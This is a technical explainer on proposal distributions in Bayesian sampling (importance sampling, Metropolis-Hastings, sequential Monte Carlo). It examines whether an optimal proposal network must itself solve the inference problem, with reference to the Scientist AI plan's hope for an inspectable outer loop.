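# Why an optimal proposal distribution must itself solve the inference problem

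## Posterior inference by sampling, and what a proposal does

Bayesian inference works out how probable each possible explanation of some observations is. Computing this exactly is infeasible for most models of any size, so statisticians use sampling algorithms. Such an algorithm draws candidate explanations from a *proposal distribution*, chosen because it is easy to draw from, and then corrects for the difference between the proposal and the *target*, the distribution the samples should have come from. In recent AI research the proposal is often a trained neural network. Some people see a safety advantage in this, because the slow, case-by-case work could happen in the sampling algorithm, which is ordinary code, and the network would only have to make suggestions. The objection is that the ideal proposal is the target itself, so training a network to propose well would amount to training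 it to do the inference.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian model has two ingredients. The *prior* p(x) is the probability of each value of the unknowns x before any data come in. The *likelihood* p(y | x) is the probability of the observations y if x were true. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution over x once y is known:

p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x) / p(y), where p(y) = Σₓ p(x) p(y | x)

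The numerator is usually easy to compute for any single candidate x. The *normalizing constant*, p(y), is harder because it is a sum over every possible x (or an integral, if x is continuous).

Occasionally the sum can be done with algebra. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) starts with a single flip of a coin of unknown bias, where the posterior has a closed form. If all biases are equally likely beforehand and the coin lands heads, the probability that the bias exceeds 0.7 rises from 0.30 to 0.51. The book's other example is a Captcha, the distorted image of text that websites use to tell people from programs. Writing code that turns a string into such an image is easy. Inferring the string from the image means, in principle, summing over all the strings that could have produced it, and there are about 57 billion six-character strings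 of digits and upper- and lowercase letters alone. Yet the posterior can be concentrated on very few strings. For one image, the noise leaves only two plausible readings, which differ in a single letter.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet given rain is easy to state. The probability of rain given wet grass depends on every other way the grass could have got wet, including causes left out of the question, such as a sprinkler. Each unmentioned yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to sum over, so thirty of them produce about a billion. This growth makes exact inference intractable even when each term is trivial to compute.

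### Three samplers and their corrections

The standard samplers avoid the sum. They need only the product p(x) p(y | x), evaluated at the candidates they happen to draw.

*Importance sampling* is the simplest. The program draws N candidates from the proposal q and gives each one an importance weight,

w(x) = p(x) p(y | x) / q(x)

so that candidates which q produces too often count for less and candidates which it produces too rarely count for more. It then divides the weights by their total and uses the weighted candidates as a stand-in for the posterior. The plain average of the undivided weights is an unbiased estimate of p(y): when one takes its expectation under q, the q in the denominator cancels and the original sum is left. This holds for any N and for any q that gives some probability to every x the posterior allows. Estimates of other quantities, such as the posterior mean of x,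 are slightly off at finite N and converge to the truth as N grows.

A poor proposal therefore leaves the estimate of p(y) right on average but noisy, often too noisy to be useful. The tutorial *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) explains that the variance generally grows exponentially with the length of the sequence being inferred. In its demonstration with five samples of a six-step sequence, nearly all the weight ends up on one sample.

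*Metropolis-Hastings* is the best-known form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of methods that wander through the space of explanations one move at a time. From the current state x, the program draws a candidate x′ from q(x′ | x) and computes

α = p(x′) p(y | x′) q(x | x′) / ( p(x) p(y | x) q(x′ | x) )

The chain moves to x′ with probability min(1, α); otherwise it stays at x and counts x again. The normalizing constant appears in both the numerator and denominator of α, so it cancels. For any q, the acceptance rule ensures that a chain whose states follow the posterior moves from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x. Once the chain's states follow the posterior, they therefore continue to do so. If the chain can also reach any state from any other and doesn't get caught in a fixed cycle, its long-run averages converge to the posterior's. How quickly they converge depends on q, and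 the results of a chain stopped early still depend on where it started.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* suits problems that one can build up in stages, such as a sequence. The program keeps a population of partial samples, called particles, and works through a series of intermediate targets, the last of which is the posterior. (One common choice is to bring in the observations one at a time.) Each stage has three steps:

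- resample the particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones drop out;
- extend each survivor by drawing its next piece from the proposal;
- reweight it, dividing the new target by the old target times the probability of the piece just drawn.

The product of the average weights from all the stages is an unbiased estimate of p(y) for any number of particles, and other estimates converge as the number of particles grows. Resampling makes a large practical difference. With ten particles and a sequence of 40 steps, *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* reports an average log-probability per step of −2.77 with resampling and −9.86 without it. The drawback is that after many stages the surviving particles tend to descend from a single ancestor, so they all share the same early part of the sequence.

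In all three cases, "exact" means only that the result is right on average, or in the limit, so any individual run may be wrong. The correction ensures this kind of exactness for almost any proposal. The choice of proposal determines how much computation is needed to get an accurate answer.

### A string of 20 bits

As a toy example, let x be a string of 20 bits, with all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings equally likely under the prior. We observe y = g(x), where g is a known function that maps each string to a different output. The likelihood is 1 if g(x) = y and 0 otherwise, so the posterior puts all its probability on one string. The normalizing constant is 2⁻²⁰ for every possible y, so the only difficulty is finding that string.

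A proposal that draws from the prior succeeds once in 1,048,576 draws on average. The program around it only has to compute g for each candidate and compare the result with y. A proposal that always gets 15 of the bits right and guesses the other five at random needs 2⁵ = 32 draws on average, and each additional correct bit halves that number. A proposal that is right every time needs one draw, but it has to invert g to compute x from y, and the program around it then only confirms the answer.

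A correct string gets importance weight 1 under blind proposing and 2⁻¹⁵ under the 15-bit proposal, which produces it 32,768 times as often. The average weight is 2⁻²⁰ in both cases, as it should be. If one of the 15 fixed bits is wrong, the true string never comes up, every weight is zero, and extra samples don't help. Such a proposal violates the condition above that q must give some probability to everything the posterior allows.

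How hard g is to invert depends on what it does. If it reverses the order of the bits, inverting it is as easy as computing it, but if it scrambles them over many rounds, the fastest known way to invert it may be some kind of search. At 20 bits one could also store all the answers in a table, but the table doubles in size with every added bit. The example is extreme in that inputs that almost produce the observed output get zero likelihood, whereas most real posteriors give such inputs some weight.

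### Why anyone asks

The question is relevant to Scientist AI, a research plan that Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025. They want a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It has two parts, a world model that generates theories that fit the data and an "inference machine" that uses those theories to answer queries. A query here is one inference problem, made up of a model, its observations and the unknowns someone asks about. They expect the inference machine to need more computation than the world model, and compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but perfect play is computationally infeasible.

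They consider MCMC but set it aside as often slow and inaccurate. They worry in particular that chains mix badly between modes, the separate peaks of a distribution. A chain that moves by small steps can spend a very long time around one group of good explanations, because it has to pass through bad ones to reach the next group. They instead propose *amortized inference*, which trains one network over many queries. Most of the computation happens during training, and a single pass through the network then approximates the posterior for each new query. They also hope that the network will generalize to unseen configurations.

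The training objective is a second reason the plan uses a network. Its only optimum is the correct posterior, unless the questions are contradictory, and the world model can generate as much training data as the developers can process. More computing power should therefore bring the network's answers closer to the correct ones. Bengio (2025) again named the Bayesian posterior as the training target in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

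The plan allows for answers that take more than one pass. Bengio and colleagues liken the network's immediate output to human intuition, which is quick and not always coherent. They suggest adding computation at run time, as the Go program AlphaGo does with tree search and recent language models do with written-out reasoning. This computation would generate explanations, arguments and proofs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a Predictor that can answer either directly or by averaging over statements proposed by a second component, the Explainer. It is not yet settled how much of the slower computation happens inside the network and how much outside it.

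One answer is to put all of the correction outside the network. The network proposes, and an explicit program, the *outer loop*, calls it repeatedly and applies one of the corrections described above. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) introduces one such design, ModelSMC, in which a language model proposes and refines candidate scientific models, and sequential Monte Carlo weights them by criteria based on how well they account for the data. Its stated aim is to replace the hand-made rules of previous systems with a common probabilistic framework for proposing, refining and selecting models.

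The safety case for an outer loop is that people can inspect it. The program can log every candidate, weight and rejection. Somebody chooses the number of rounds, and the correction is a few lines of code that a reviewer can check against a textbook. Computation inside a network leaves no such record. Bengio and colleagues say that a network's weights and activations are not interpretable by default, and they expect the inference machine's more intuitive answers to generally stay that way, although they want users to be able to ask for explanations in increasing detail. An outer loop doesn't make the network more interpretable, but the hope is that it reduces how much computation happens inside the network.

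### The argument in four premises

According to the objection, good training works against that hope. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The best proposal for a query is the posterior of that query.
2. Training a network for the quality of its proposals aims at the best proposal.
3. Hard posteriors need iterative computation that is specific to the query. No short, fixed calculation leads from y to a good x.
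4. A network can carry out such computation within a single pass, and training can find the weights that do it.

Training therefore pushes the proposal to refine a candidate answer repeatedly within a single pass, where the outer loop has no access to the intermediate steps.

The premises about the best proposal and the aim of training are mathematical, and they depend on what "best" means. Premise 3, about the difficulty of problems, is false for many of them. For example, the posterior for the coin takes one line of algebra. Premise 4 is partly empirical, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If g takes many rounds to undo and the network has too few layers to do it, the proposal may stay at 15 bits however much we train it, in which case the outer loop will still need 32 draws for every query.

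## Why the best one-shot proposal is the posterior, and why training aims at it

Premise 1 holds exactly for samplers that draw a complete candidate in one go, as long as "best" means the least noise per draw and we ignore the computation needed to run the proposal. The proof takes a few lines.

### The variance of the weights

By Bayes' rule, prior times likelihood equals p(y) times the posterior. The importance weight is therefore

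w(x) = p(y) · p(x | y) / q(x)

and the only part that varies between candidates is the ratio of posterior to proposal. Under q that ratio averages 1. The variance of the weight, relative to p(y)², is

Var[w] / p(y)² = Σₓ p(x | y)² / q(x) − 1 = Σₓ (p(x | y) − q(x))² / q(x)

The sum on the right is the chi-squared divergence, χ². Each term is a square divided by a positive number, so the sum is zero only if q(x) equals p(x | y) for every x. In that case every weight equals p(y). Otherwise, averaging the weights of N draws divides the relative variance by N.

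In the 20-bit problem, χ² is one over the probability of proposing the true string, minus one. It is 1,048,575 for blind proposing, 31 for the proposal that gets 15 bits right, and 0 for the one that inverts g.

Suppose a network can draw from the posterior and compute the probability of each draw, as importance sampling requires. Dividing prior times likelihood by that probability gives p(y) exactly from a single draw, which is why the variance is zero. Since p(y) is an intractable sum over all explanations, such a network has in effect already computed that sum.

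A proposal that is too narrow can be much worse than one that is too wide. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* warns that the weights can have infinite variance if the proposal has lighter tails than the target. For example, suppose the posterior is a normal distribution with variance 1, and the proposal is a normal distribution with the same mean but variance s². Then 1 + χ² = s² / √(2s² − 1), so χ² is only 0.15 when the proposal has twice the right variance, but infinite when it has half.

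A proposal can also give each unknown its correct probability and still be poor, because it ignores how the unknowns depend on each other. Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, give an example with two yes-or-no unknowns, one of which is true exactly when the other is. Each has posterior probability 0.001. A proposal that draws the two independently, each with its correct probability, produces the double yes once in a million draws instead of once in a thousand, and gives it a weight of 1,000 times p(y). The formula above gives a χ² of only 1, but almost all of it comes from that one-in-a-million draw. A run of a thousand draws would nearly always miss the double yes, so its estimated probability would be zero, and the weights would be almost equal apart from a couple of zeros. With ten independent pairs of this kind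 in one model, 1 + χ² would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Douglas and colleagues address this by drawing one unknown, feeding it back into the network as if it were observed, and then drawing the next. If the conditional probability the network computes at each step is right, the product of these probabilities is the full joint posterior, which is the distribution premise 1 refers to. This takes one network call per unknown.

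### Independent proposals in Metropolis-Hastings

Metropolis-Hastings also has a one-shot version, the *independence sampler*, whose proposal ignores the current state. Its acceptance ratio is the ratio of two importance weights, α = w(x′) / w(x). If q is the posterior, all weights are equal, the chain accepts every candidate, and its states are independent draws from the posterior.

For any other proposal, the speed of convergence depends on M, the largest value of p(x | y) / q(x) over all x. The chance that the chain proposes and accepts a particular x′ is q(x′) · min(1, w(x′) / w(x)), which is the smaller of q(x′) and p(x′ | y) · p(y) / w(x). The first is at least p(x′ | y) / M by the definition of M, and the second is too because no weight exceeds M · p(y). So one can think of each step as replacing the current state, with probability 1/M, with a fresh draw from the posterior. The chance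 that this has not happened after n steps is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, and the chain's probability for any event differs from the posterior's by at most that much. Mengersen and Tweedie proved this bound in 1996 and also showed that if the ratio has no upper limit, the error does not shrink at any such geometric rate.

M can be very large while χ² is small. In the linked-pair example, χ² is 1 and M is 1,000, and a chain that reaches the double yes typically stays there for about a thousand steps before it accepts another candidate. With the normal distributions, M is infinite whenever the proposal is narrower than the posterior, but χ² stays finite until the proposal's variance falls to half the posterior's. How well importance sampling works depends on an average over all candidates, whereas the independence sampler depends on the single worst one. The two criteria still have the same optimum. M is at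 least 1, since both distributions sum to 1, and it equals 1 only when they are identical.

### When the question is known in advance

The posterior is the best proposal for someone who wants samples but doesn't yet know what they will use them for. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (Goliński, Wood and Rainforth, 2019) explains what changes when the goal is known to be estimating the posterior mean μ of some function f(x). For instance, f(x) might be the loss from a decision if x is true, or it might be 1 if a certain event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so that μ is the probability of the event.

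If p(y) is known, the program can average f(x) p(x | y) / q(x) over its draws. The proposal with the lowest variance is then

q*(x) ∝ |f(x)| · p(x | y)

When f is never negative, the estimate from this proposal has zero variance. The proposal's normalizing constant is μ, so f(x) p(x | y) / q*(x) equals μ for every x that can be drawn from it.

Usually p(y) is unknown, and the program divides by the total of the weights instead, which is called self-normalizing. For large N, the error of the resulting ratio behaves like an average of (f(x) − μ) p(x | y) / q(x). Here f − μ has taken the place of f, and the best proposal becomes

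q*(x) ∝ |f(x) − μ| · p(x | y)

Its mean squared error is (E|f(x) − μ|)² / N, where the expectation is over the posterior. No proposal has a lower error under self-normalization, and the error is zero only if f is constant.

These exceptions can matter a lot. Suppose an event has a posterior probability of 1%. If the program samples from the posterior, an average of one draw in a hundred falls inside the event. The best self-normalized proposal puts half of its draws there, and the formulas imply that it needs about 25 times fewer draws for the same accuracy. For an event with a posterior probability of 50%, |f − μ| is the same everywhere, so the posterior is again the best proposal.

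However, the new optimum is generally no easier to compute. Both formulas contain the posterior as a factor, and the self-normalized one also contains μ, the number the program is meant to compute. Goliński and colleagues accept that these proposals can't be achieved in practice and use them as a guide to what a good proposal should look like.

For some questions, |f(x)| p(x | y) is trivial to sample from. If someone asks how probable one particular string is given y, f is 1 for that string and 0 for all others, so the best proposal always returns that string, which requires no inference. But this gives only the string's prior times its likelihood. To get the posterior probability, the program still has to divide by p(y), and the best proposal for estimating p(y) is the posterior.

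Amortized Monte Carlo integration (AMCI), the method in the paper, trains separate proposals for the positive part of f, the negative part of f and p(y), then combines the three estimates. With perfect proposals, one draw from each gives μ exactly. AMCI trains the proposal for p(y) to approximate the posterior, using the ordinary loss for amortized inference.

The savings in the experiments were large. One test asked for the probability that a normally distributed unknown exceeds a threshold, often far out in the tail. A sampler that used the learned posterior as its proposal typically placed no draws there. Goliński and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline, a self-normalized sampler that drew from a mixture of AMCI's own proposals. It needed about a thousand times as many samples as AMCI for the same relative error, though AMCI's advantage over it was smaller in five dimensions. Another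 test used a simulator of tumour growth to predict, from two noisy measurements, the expected loss from giving a cancer patient an invasive treatment. There the posterior proposal needed about 10,000 samples to match AMCI with two from each of its proposals. When f barely changes the shape of the posterior, AMCI offers little benefit and can even do worse, because it loses the cancellation of errors that occurs when the same samples are used for both parts of the ratio.

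Knowing the question can therefore save a great many draws, but constructing the proposals still requires inference. They have to combine the posterior with the question, and at least one still has to target the posterior itself.

### The loss that trains a proposal

Premise 2 is about what training rewards. Paige and Wood (2016), in *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models*, train a network that takes in the observations y and puts out a proposal q(x | y). Their loss uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

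KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

which is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken over draws from p. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The loss is the KL divergence from posterior to proposal, averaged over the data that the model could generate. If η stands for the network's adjustable parameters,

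J(η) = E over p(y) of KL( p(x | y) ‖ q(x | y) )
  = E over p(x, y) of [ log p(x | y) − log q(x | y) ]
  = −E over p(x, y) of log q(x | y) + constant

The last step can drop log p(x | y) because that term doesn't depend on η. This removes the only quantity that nobody can compute. Training draws x from the prior, runs the model forward to produce y, gives the network only y as input, and adjusts η so that the network assigns more probability to the x that produced y. This works because that x is a draw from the posterior given y. The model can produce as many of these pairs as needed, and training requires neither the model's probabilities nor their gradients.

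The constant is minus the average entropy of the posterior, which measures how uncertain x remains once y is known. The average of −log q(x | y) therefore cannot fall below that entropy, and equals it only if q is the posterior for every y that the model can generate.

In the 20-bit problem the entropy is zero, because y determines x. Blind proposing has a loss of 20 × log 2 = 13.9 nats, the 15-bit proposal has 3.5, and the one that always finds the string has 0. Each additional correct bit, including the last, reduces the loss by 0.69 nats. The loss doesn't account for the fact that an outer loop could find the remaining five bits with 32 draws that each take little computation, or for the computation the network does to find them itself.

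This is the objective of amortized inference, and Paige and Wood present their method under that name. Goliński and colleagues cite inference compilation, which Le, Baydin and Wood introduced in 2017 for probabilistic programs, as another method that trains on pairs drawn from the model. The objective is the same whether the network's output will be used as a proposal or as the final estimate. Paige and Wood note that the network's samples could sometimes be used directly, without weighting. Douglas and colleagues use a single network both to estimate the posterior probabilities roughly and to supply proposals for importance sampling. Mixing it into the proposals at a weight of 25% brought the estimates to a correlation of over 95% with the reference values after 250,000 samples, compared with 92% after 2 million samples without the network.

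On easy problems, training produces a proposal close to the posterior. In one of Paige and Wood's examples, a network infers the three coefficients of a quadratic curve from noisy points. Even without weighting, the curves proposed by a network with two hidden layers of 300 units were close to those from a long MCMC run, though slightly more spread out. The example shows that a network trained to propose can usefully approximate the posterior, but with only three unknowns it is a weak test of premise 3.

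Developers can choose the distribution p(y) that the training objective averages over. Goliński and colleagues observe that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, since it only determines how much training prioritizes one data set over another. A network with unlimited capacity would match the posterior for every data set whatever the choice of p(y), but a limited one will do best on the kinds of data that come up often in training and may do badly on rare ones.

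### When the network cannot fit the posterior

Other losses share this optimum. They differ in the compromise that they settle for when the posterior is beyond what the network can represent.

Paige and Wood's loss averages over the posterior, so it heavily penalizes a proposal for giving little probability to something likely under the posterior. The network therefore spreads its proposals over all the good explanations and some bad ones between them. If the network can only draw unknowns independently, the loss is lowest when each unknown has its correct individual probability. In the linked pair, this is the proposal that Douglas and colleagues warn against. Its KL divergence from the posterior is only 0.008 nats, even though it proposes the double yes a thousand times too rarely. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee well-behaved weights.

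The *reverse* KL divergence, KL(q ‖ posterior), averages over the proposal's draws. It equals log p(y) minus the average of log w(x) under q. Since log p(y) doesn't depend on the proposal, maximizing the average log weight minimizes the divergence. Variational autoencoders, which learn a model and its inference network together, are trained this way. The drawback is that regions the proposal never visits contribute nothing to the average. Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018) note in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* that this divergence tends to favour a proposal that covers one of the posterior's modes over one that covers them all.

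Suppose the posterior consists of two equally likely normal peaks, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the proposal must be a single normal distribution. One candidate, with mean 0 and variance 9.25, is wide enough to cover both peaks. The other matches the right-hand peak exactly.

| Proposal | KL from posterior to proposal | KL from proposal to posterior | Relative variance of the weights |
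|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, covers both peaks | 1.1 nats | 5.8 nats | 2.5 |
| Narrow, covers one peak | 35.3 nats | 0.7 nats | about 10⁶² |

Paige and Wood's loss is lower for the wide proposal, while the reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. The narrow proposal is useless for importance sampling because in practice it never draws from the left-hand peak. Checking the weights of its draws would not reveal the problem, since they all equal half of p(y). Paige and Wood chose their direction of the KL partly because it leads to approximations that are better suited to later correction by a sampler.

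A third option is the *log-variance loss*, the variance of log w(x) over draws from a reference distribution r. It is zero when all the weights are equal wherever r puts probability, which again means that q is proportional to the posterior there. Its gradient (the direction in η that increases the loss fastest) is −2 times the covariance, under r, between log w(x) and the gradient of log q(x | y). If r is the current proposal, this is exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL, so training favours a single peak in the same way. With a broader r, the network must make the weights equal across a wider region, including at peaks that its own draws would have missed.

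The losses for GFlowNets (generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score) are closely related. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, use one to fine-tune a language model. The unknown is a hidden piece of text z, such as the missing sentence in a story or the reasoning between a question and its answer. The score R is the original model's probability for the whole passage with z filled in. For every pair of positions i < j in z, the loss contains the square of

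log [ R(z₁…ᵢ) · q(zᵢ₊₁…ⱼ | z₁…ᵢ) · q(stop | z₁…ⱼ) / ( R(z₁…ⱼ) · q(stop | z₁…ᵢ) ) ]

This term is zero when the probability of stopping at i and the probability of continuing and then stopping at j are in the same ratio as the two scores. If this holds throughout, the fine-tuned model samples hidden texts from the posterior.

The method worked well on small tasks. On arithmetic problems with a calculator as a tool, the fine-tuned model got 95.2% right on simple problems and 75.4% on hard ones, compared with 72.1% and 19.6% for supervised fine-tuning. On problems outside the range of the training data, it got 40.7%, compared with 12.8%. To answer a question, the model samples many chains of reasoning and takes the answer that is most likely under the original model. The network serves as the posterior sampler, with no importance weights to correct its samples.

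When the network can't fit the posterior, the GFlowNet loss behaves much like the log-variance loss, since both penalize squared errors in log probability on the texts used in training. If those texts all come from the network itself, explanations it never generates don't affect the loss. Hu and colleagues list exploration as a remaining challenge.

### The fading gradient

There is one important qualification to premise 2. The losses so far judge each draw on its own, but one could also train a proposal on the result of the whole outer loop. A common way to do this is to maximize

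L_K = E[ log( (1/K) Σₖ w(xₖ) ) ]

where the K candidates come from the proposal. For K = 1 this is the average log weight, and so equivalent to the reverse KL. As K grows, L_K rises towards log p(y).

For large K, the average of the weights is close to p(y), and expanding the logarithm around that value gives

L_K ≈ log p(y) − χ² / (2K)

with the same χ² as before. This objective is thus an excellent match for premise 1, because it rewards the proposal for reducing the variance of the importance weights. Rainforth and colleagues derive the corresponding result for the gradient and remark that its direction is arguably the ideal one. But the reward shrinks in proportion to 1/K. With enough samples the estimate of p(y) is accurate whatever the proposal, and improving the proposal hardly changes it.

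The noise shrinks more slowly, because each gradient estimate is a weighted average over K draws and its standard deviation falls only as 1/√K. The signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the size of the expected gradient divided by its standard deviation, therefore falls as (1/K) / (1/√K) = 1/√K. Going from one sample to a hundred cuts the ratio by a factor of ten. Averaging over M independent repetitions raises it by a factor of √M, so it takes a hundred repetitions of the hundred-sample estimate to restore the one-sample ratio.

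Rainforth and colleagues confirmed the rate in a 20-dimensional normal model where they could calculate the correct answer. The ratio for the proposal network fell as predicted from K = 1 onwards, and at large K the estimated gradient was almost as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. The better direction at large K didn't make up for the extra noise in this model. They then trained networks on images of handwritten digits with 64 samples per image, and measured each proposal by how many equally weighted samples its weighted samples were equivalent to. The network trained with K = 64 did particularly badly on this measure, while networks trained with K = 1, or with the 64 samples split into smaller groups, did much better.

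A strong outer loop would help the safety argument if it reduced the training pressure on the network inside it, because developers could then train the two together and expect the network to stay simple.

But Tucker, Lawson and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives*, showed that the weak signal is a fault of the estimator and not necessarily of the objective. Their method applies to continuous unknowns, where the network can produce each draw by transforming random noise, so that a small change in η moves the draw smoothly. The standard estimator then has two parts. One measures the effect of moving the draws, and the other the effect of changing the probability that the proposal assigns to draws where they are. The latter part is noisy, and its noise doesn't disappear even when the proposal is perfect. Tucker and colleagues rewrote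 it in terms of moving the draws as well, after which much of the expression cancels and leaves

Σᵢ ( wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ )² · (∂ log wᵢ / ∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ / ∂η)

If q is the posterior, log w is the same for every x, its derivative is zero, and the estimate has no noise. Otherwise each squared share of the weight is around 1/K². The sum of K such terms is about 1/K, as it must be, but its noise is only about √K / K² = K^(−3/2), so the signal-to-noise ratio improves as √K. Tucker and colleagues call their derivation of this rate informal, but when they repeated the experiment with the normal model, the ratio rose with K while the standard estimator's went to zero. On the digit images, the new estimator reduced the noise and improved the results without additional computation.

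The formula doesn't apply to discrete unknowns, such as text or strings of bits, because they can't be moved smoothly. The "wake" update handles these cases by reweighting the proposal's own draws to estimate the gradient of Paige and Wood's kind of loss. Its signal doesn't fade as K grows either, but it is not always stable. When Tucker and colleagues trained networks to complete the bottom half of a digit from the top half, the wake update became erratic late in training. They suspect this happened because the update doesn't optimize a single consistent objective for the model and the proposal.

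Even with the better estimator, the expected gradient is still K times smaller. This alone matters little, because common optimizers such as Adam rescale their steps to the typical size of the gradient. It would matter if the loss also included a fixed penalty for computation inside the network, because the benefit of a better proposal, χ² / (2K), would then trade off against that penalty. Training on simulated pairs, as Paige and Wood do, avoids the problem because the loss involves one pair at a time and doesn't depend on how many samples the outer loop will later draw.

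## What the best proposal must know in samplers that move step by step

Premise 1 concerns proposals that produce a whole explanation at once, but many samplers work in steps. An MCMC chain can change one unknown at a time, and sequential Monte Carlo adds one piece of the answer at a time, so it is less obvious that their best proposals require knowledge of the posterior.

### Small moves in a Markov chain

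A *local proposal* changes only a small part of the current state. The classic example, the Gibbs update, redraws one unknown from its posterior distribution given the current values of all the others. If the unknown is a single bit, the program solves this small inference problem exactly with two easy calculations. It computes prior times likelihood for each value, then picks a value with probability proportional to the result. Metropolis-Hastings always accepts the draw, because the ratio of proposal probabilities cancels the ratio of posterior probabilities.

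An independence sampler improves as its proposal approaches the posterior. A Gibbs update can't be judged this way, because it can only reach states that differ from the current one in a single place. The relevant standard is how fast the whole chain mixes. The usual measure is the *spectral gap*, the distance between the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, which is always 1, and the next largest. A large gap means good mixing. *Mixing efficiency of trans-model Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2026) applies this measure to chains that jump between models.

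Perfect local updates can mix very well or very badly. Suppose each correct bit of a 20-bit string made the observations ten times as likely, whatever the other bits were. One pass of Gibbs updates over the string would give an exact draw from the posterior, with each bit right with probability 10/11. In the original 20-bit problem, only the true string has any likelihood. If we give all the wrong strings the same tiny likelihood so that a chain can start somewhere, a chain that makes Gibbs updates to randomly chosen bits moves at random until it hits the true string. This takes about 1.2 million updates on average, slightly more than blind proposing needs.

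A cleverer one-bit proposal could do better, but not by much. The acceptance rule preserves the posterior, under which all wrong strings are equally likely, so a chain that starts on a random wrong string never becomes more likely to be on any particular one. At any later step, the chance that it is on one of the true string's 20 neighbours is at most 20 in 1,048,575. The chain must pass through a neighbour to reach the true string, so it needs more than 26,000 steps for an even chance of success, even if the true string is built into the proposal. When the likelihood offers no guidance, small moves combined with the correction limit the benefit of a proposal that solves the problem internally, so requiring small moves is a candidate safety limit.

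The linked pair from the previous section shows a different failure. If one unknown is false, the other must be false too, so a Gibbs chain that redraws one unknown at a time and starts with both false never reaches the state where both are true. Redrawing both together fixes this. Larger blocks prevent more failures of this kind, but a block of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values to compare, and redrawing a block that contains every unknown means sampling from the posterior itself.

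### Chains that beat independent draws

Even if moves can be of any size, independent draws from the posterior are not always the best a chain can do. Suppose someone wants the posterior mean of a function f. The relevant measure of error is the *asymptotic variance*, the variance of the long-run average multiplied by the number of steps. Independent draws from the posterior have an asymptotic variance equal to the posterior variance of f. For a *reversible* chain, which in the long run makes each move as often as its opposite, it is

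v(f) = Σₖ aₖ² · (1 + λₖ) / (1 − λₖ)

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues other than the top one, and the aₖ² are the parts into which the corresponding eigenvectors divide the variance of f. With independent draws every λₖ is 0. An eigenvalue of 0.8 multiplies its part of the variance by nine, and an eigenvalue of −0.8 divides it by nine.

Negative eigenvalues occur when successive draws are negatively correlated. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable halves, and f is 1 in one half and 0 in the other. A chain that switches halves in nine steps out of ten, and draws from the posterior within the half it lands in, has an eigenvalue of −0.8 for f. It therefore needs only a ninth as many steps as independent sampling for the same accuracy. But building this chain requires knowing where the halves are and how to sample within each, so it still requires solving the inference problem.

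No chain can gain this much for every f at once. *Optimal Spectral Structure of Reversible Stochastic Matrices* (Frigessi, Hwang and Younes, 1992) identifies the reversible chain whose eigenvalues are lowest when compared in order from the largest down, and uses it to construct a sampling scheme with the best possible worst case. That worst case is at most slightly better than independent draws. The eigenvalues of a chain with K states add up to the sum of its probabilities of staying put, which can't be negative. One eigenvalue is 1, so the largest of the others is at least −1/(K − 1). For the least favourable f, the asymptotic variance is therefore at least 1 − 2/K times that of independent draws, so with a million possible explanations the saving is at most two parts in a million.

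This small saving comes from repeating the current state less often. Peskun proved in 1973 that if two reversible chains have the same long-run distribution, and one is at least as likely as the other to make every move between different states, then its asymptotic variance is no higher for any f. Neal and Rosenthal (2023), in *Efficiency of Reversible MCMC Methods*, say that a chain whose asymptotic variance is no higher for every f *efficiency-dominates* the other. An independent draw from the posterior repeats the current state x with probability p(x | y). A chain that instead proposes from the posterior with x removed, and then applies the acceptance rule, efficiency-dominates it. The same idea improves local updates. Frigessi and colleagues modified the Gibbs sampler for lattice models in a way that lowers its asymptotic variance at all temperatures, however flat or peaked the distribution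 is.

Chains that aren't reversible can reduce asymptotic variance further. *Variational Formulas of Asymptotic Variance for General Discrete-time Markov Chains* (2020) extends Peskun's theorem to them and gives a new way of reducing the variance of a reversible chain. In an extreme case, a program that cycles through a list of K equally likely explanations in a fixed order has zero asymptotic variance for every f, but someone has to compile the list first.

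The claim that the ideal MCMC proposal is the posterior is exactly true only for independence samplers. Chains that estimate every quantity more accurately than independent draws still need the posterior, or something equivalent. Gibbs updates need only the local conditionals, so they mix slowly whenever those conditionals are a poor guide to the full posterior.

### One observation ahead, or all of them

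In sequential Monte Carlo, the best proposal depends on how far ahead it looks. Let the unknown consist of n pieces x₁, …, xₙ. At each stage t there is an observation yₜ, which depends only on the pieces up to t. The usual intermediate target is the posterior given the observations so far. Given a partial sample x₁…ₜ₋₁, the proposal that adds the least noise to the weights at stage t is

q(xₜ | x₁…ₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁…ₜ₋₁, y₁…ₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…ₜ₋₁) · p(yₜ | x₁…ₜ)

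This is the *locally optimal* proposal. It uses the next observation and ignores all later ones.

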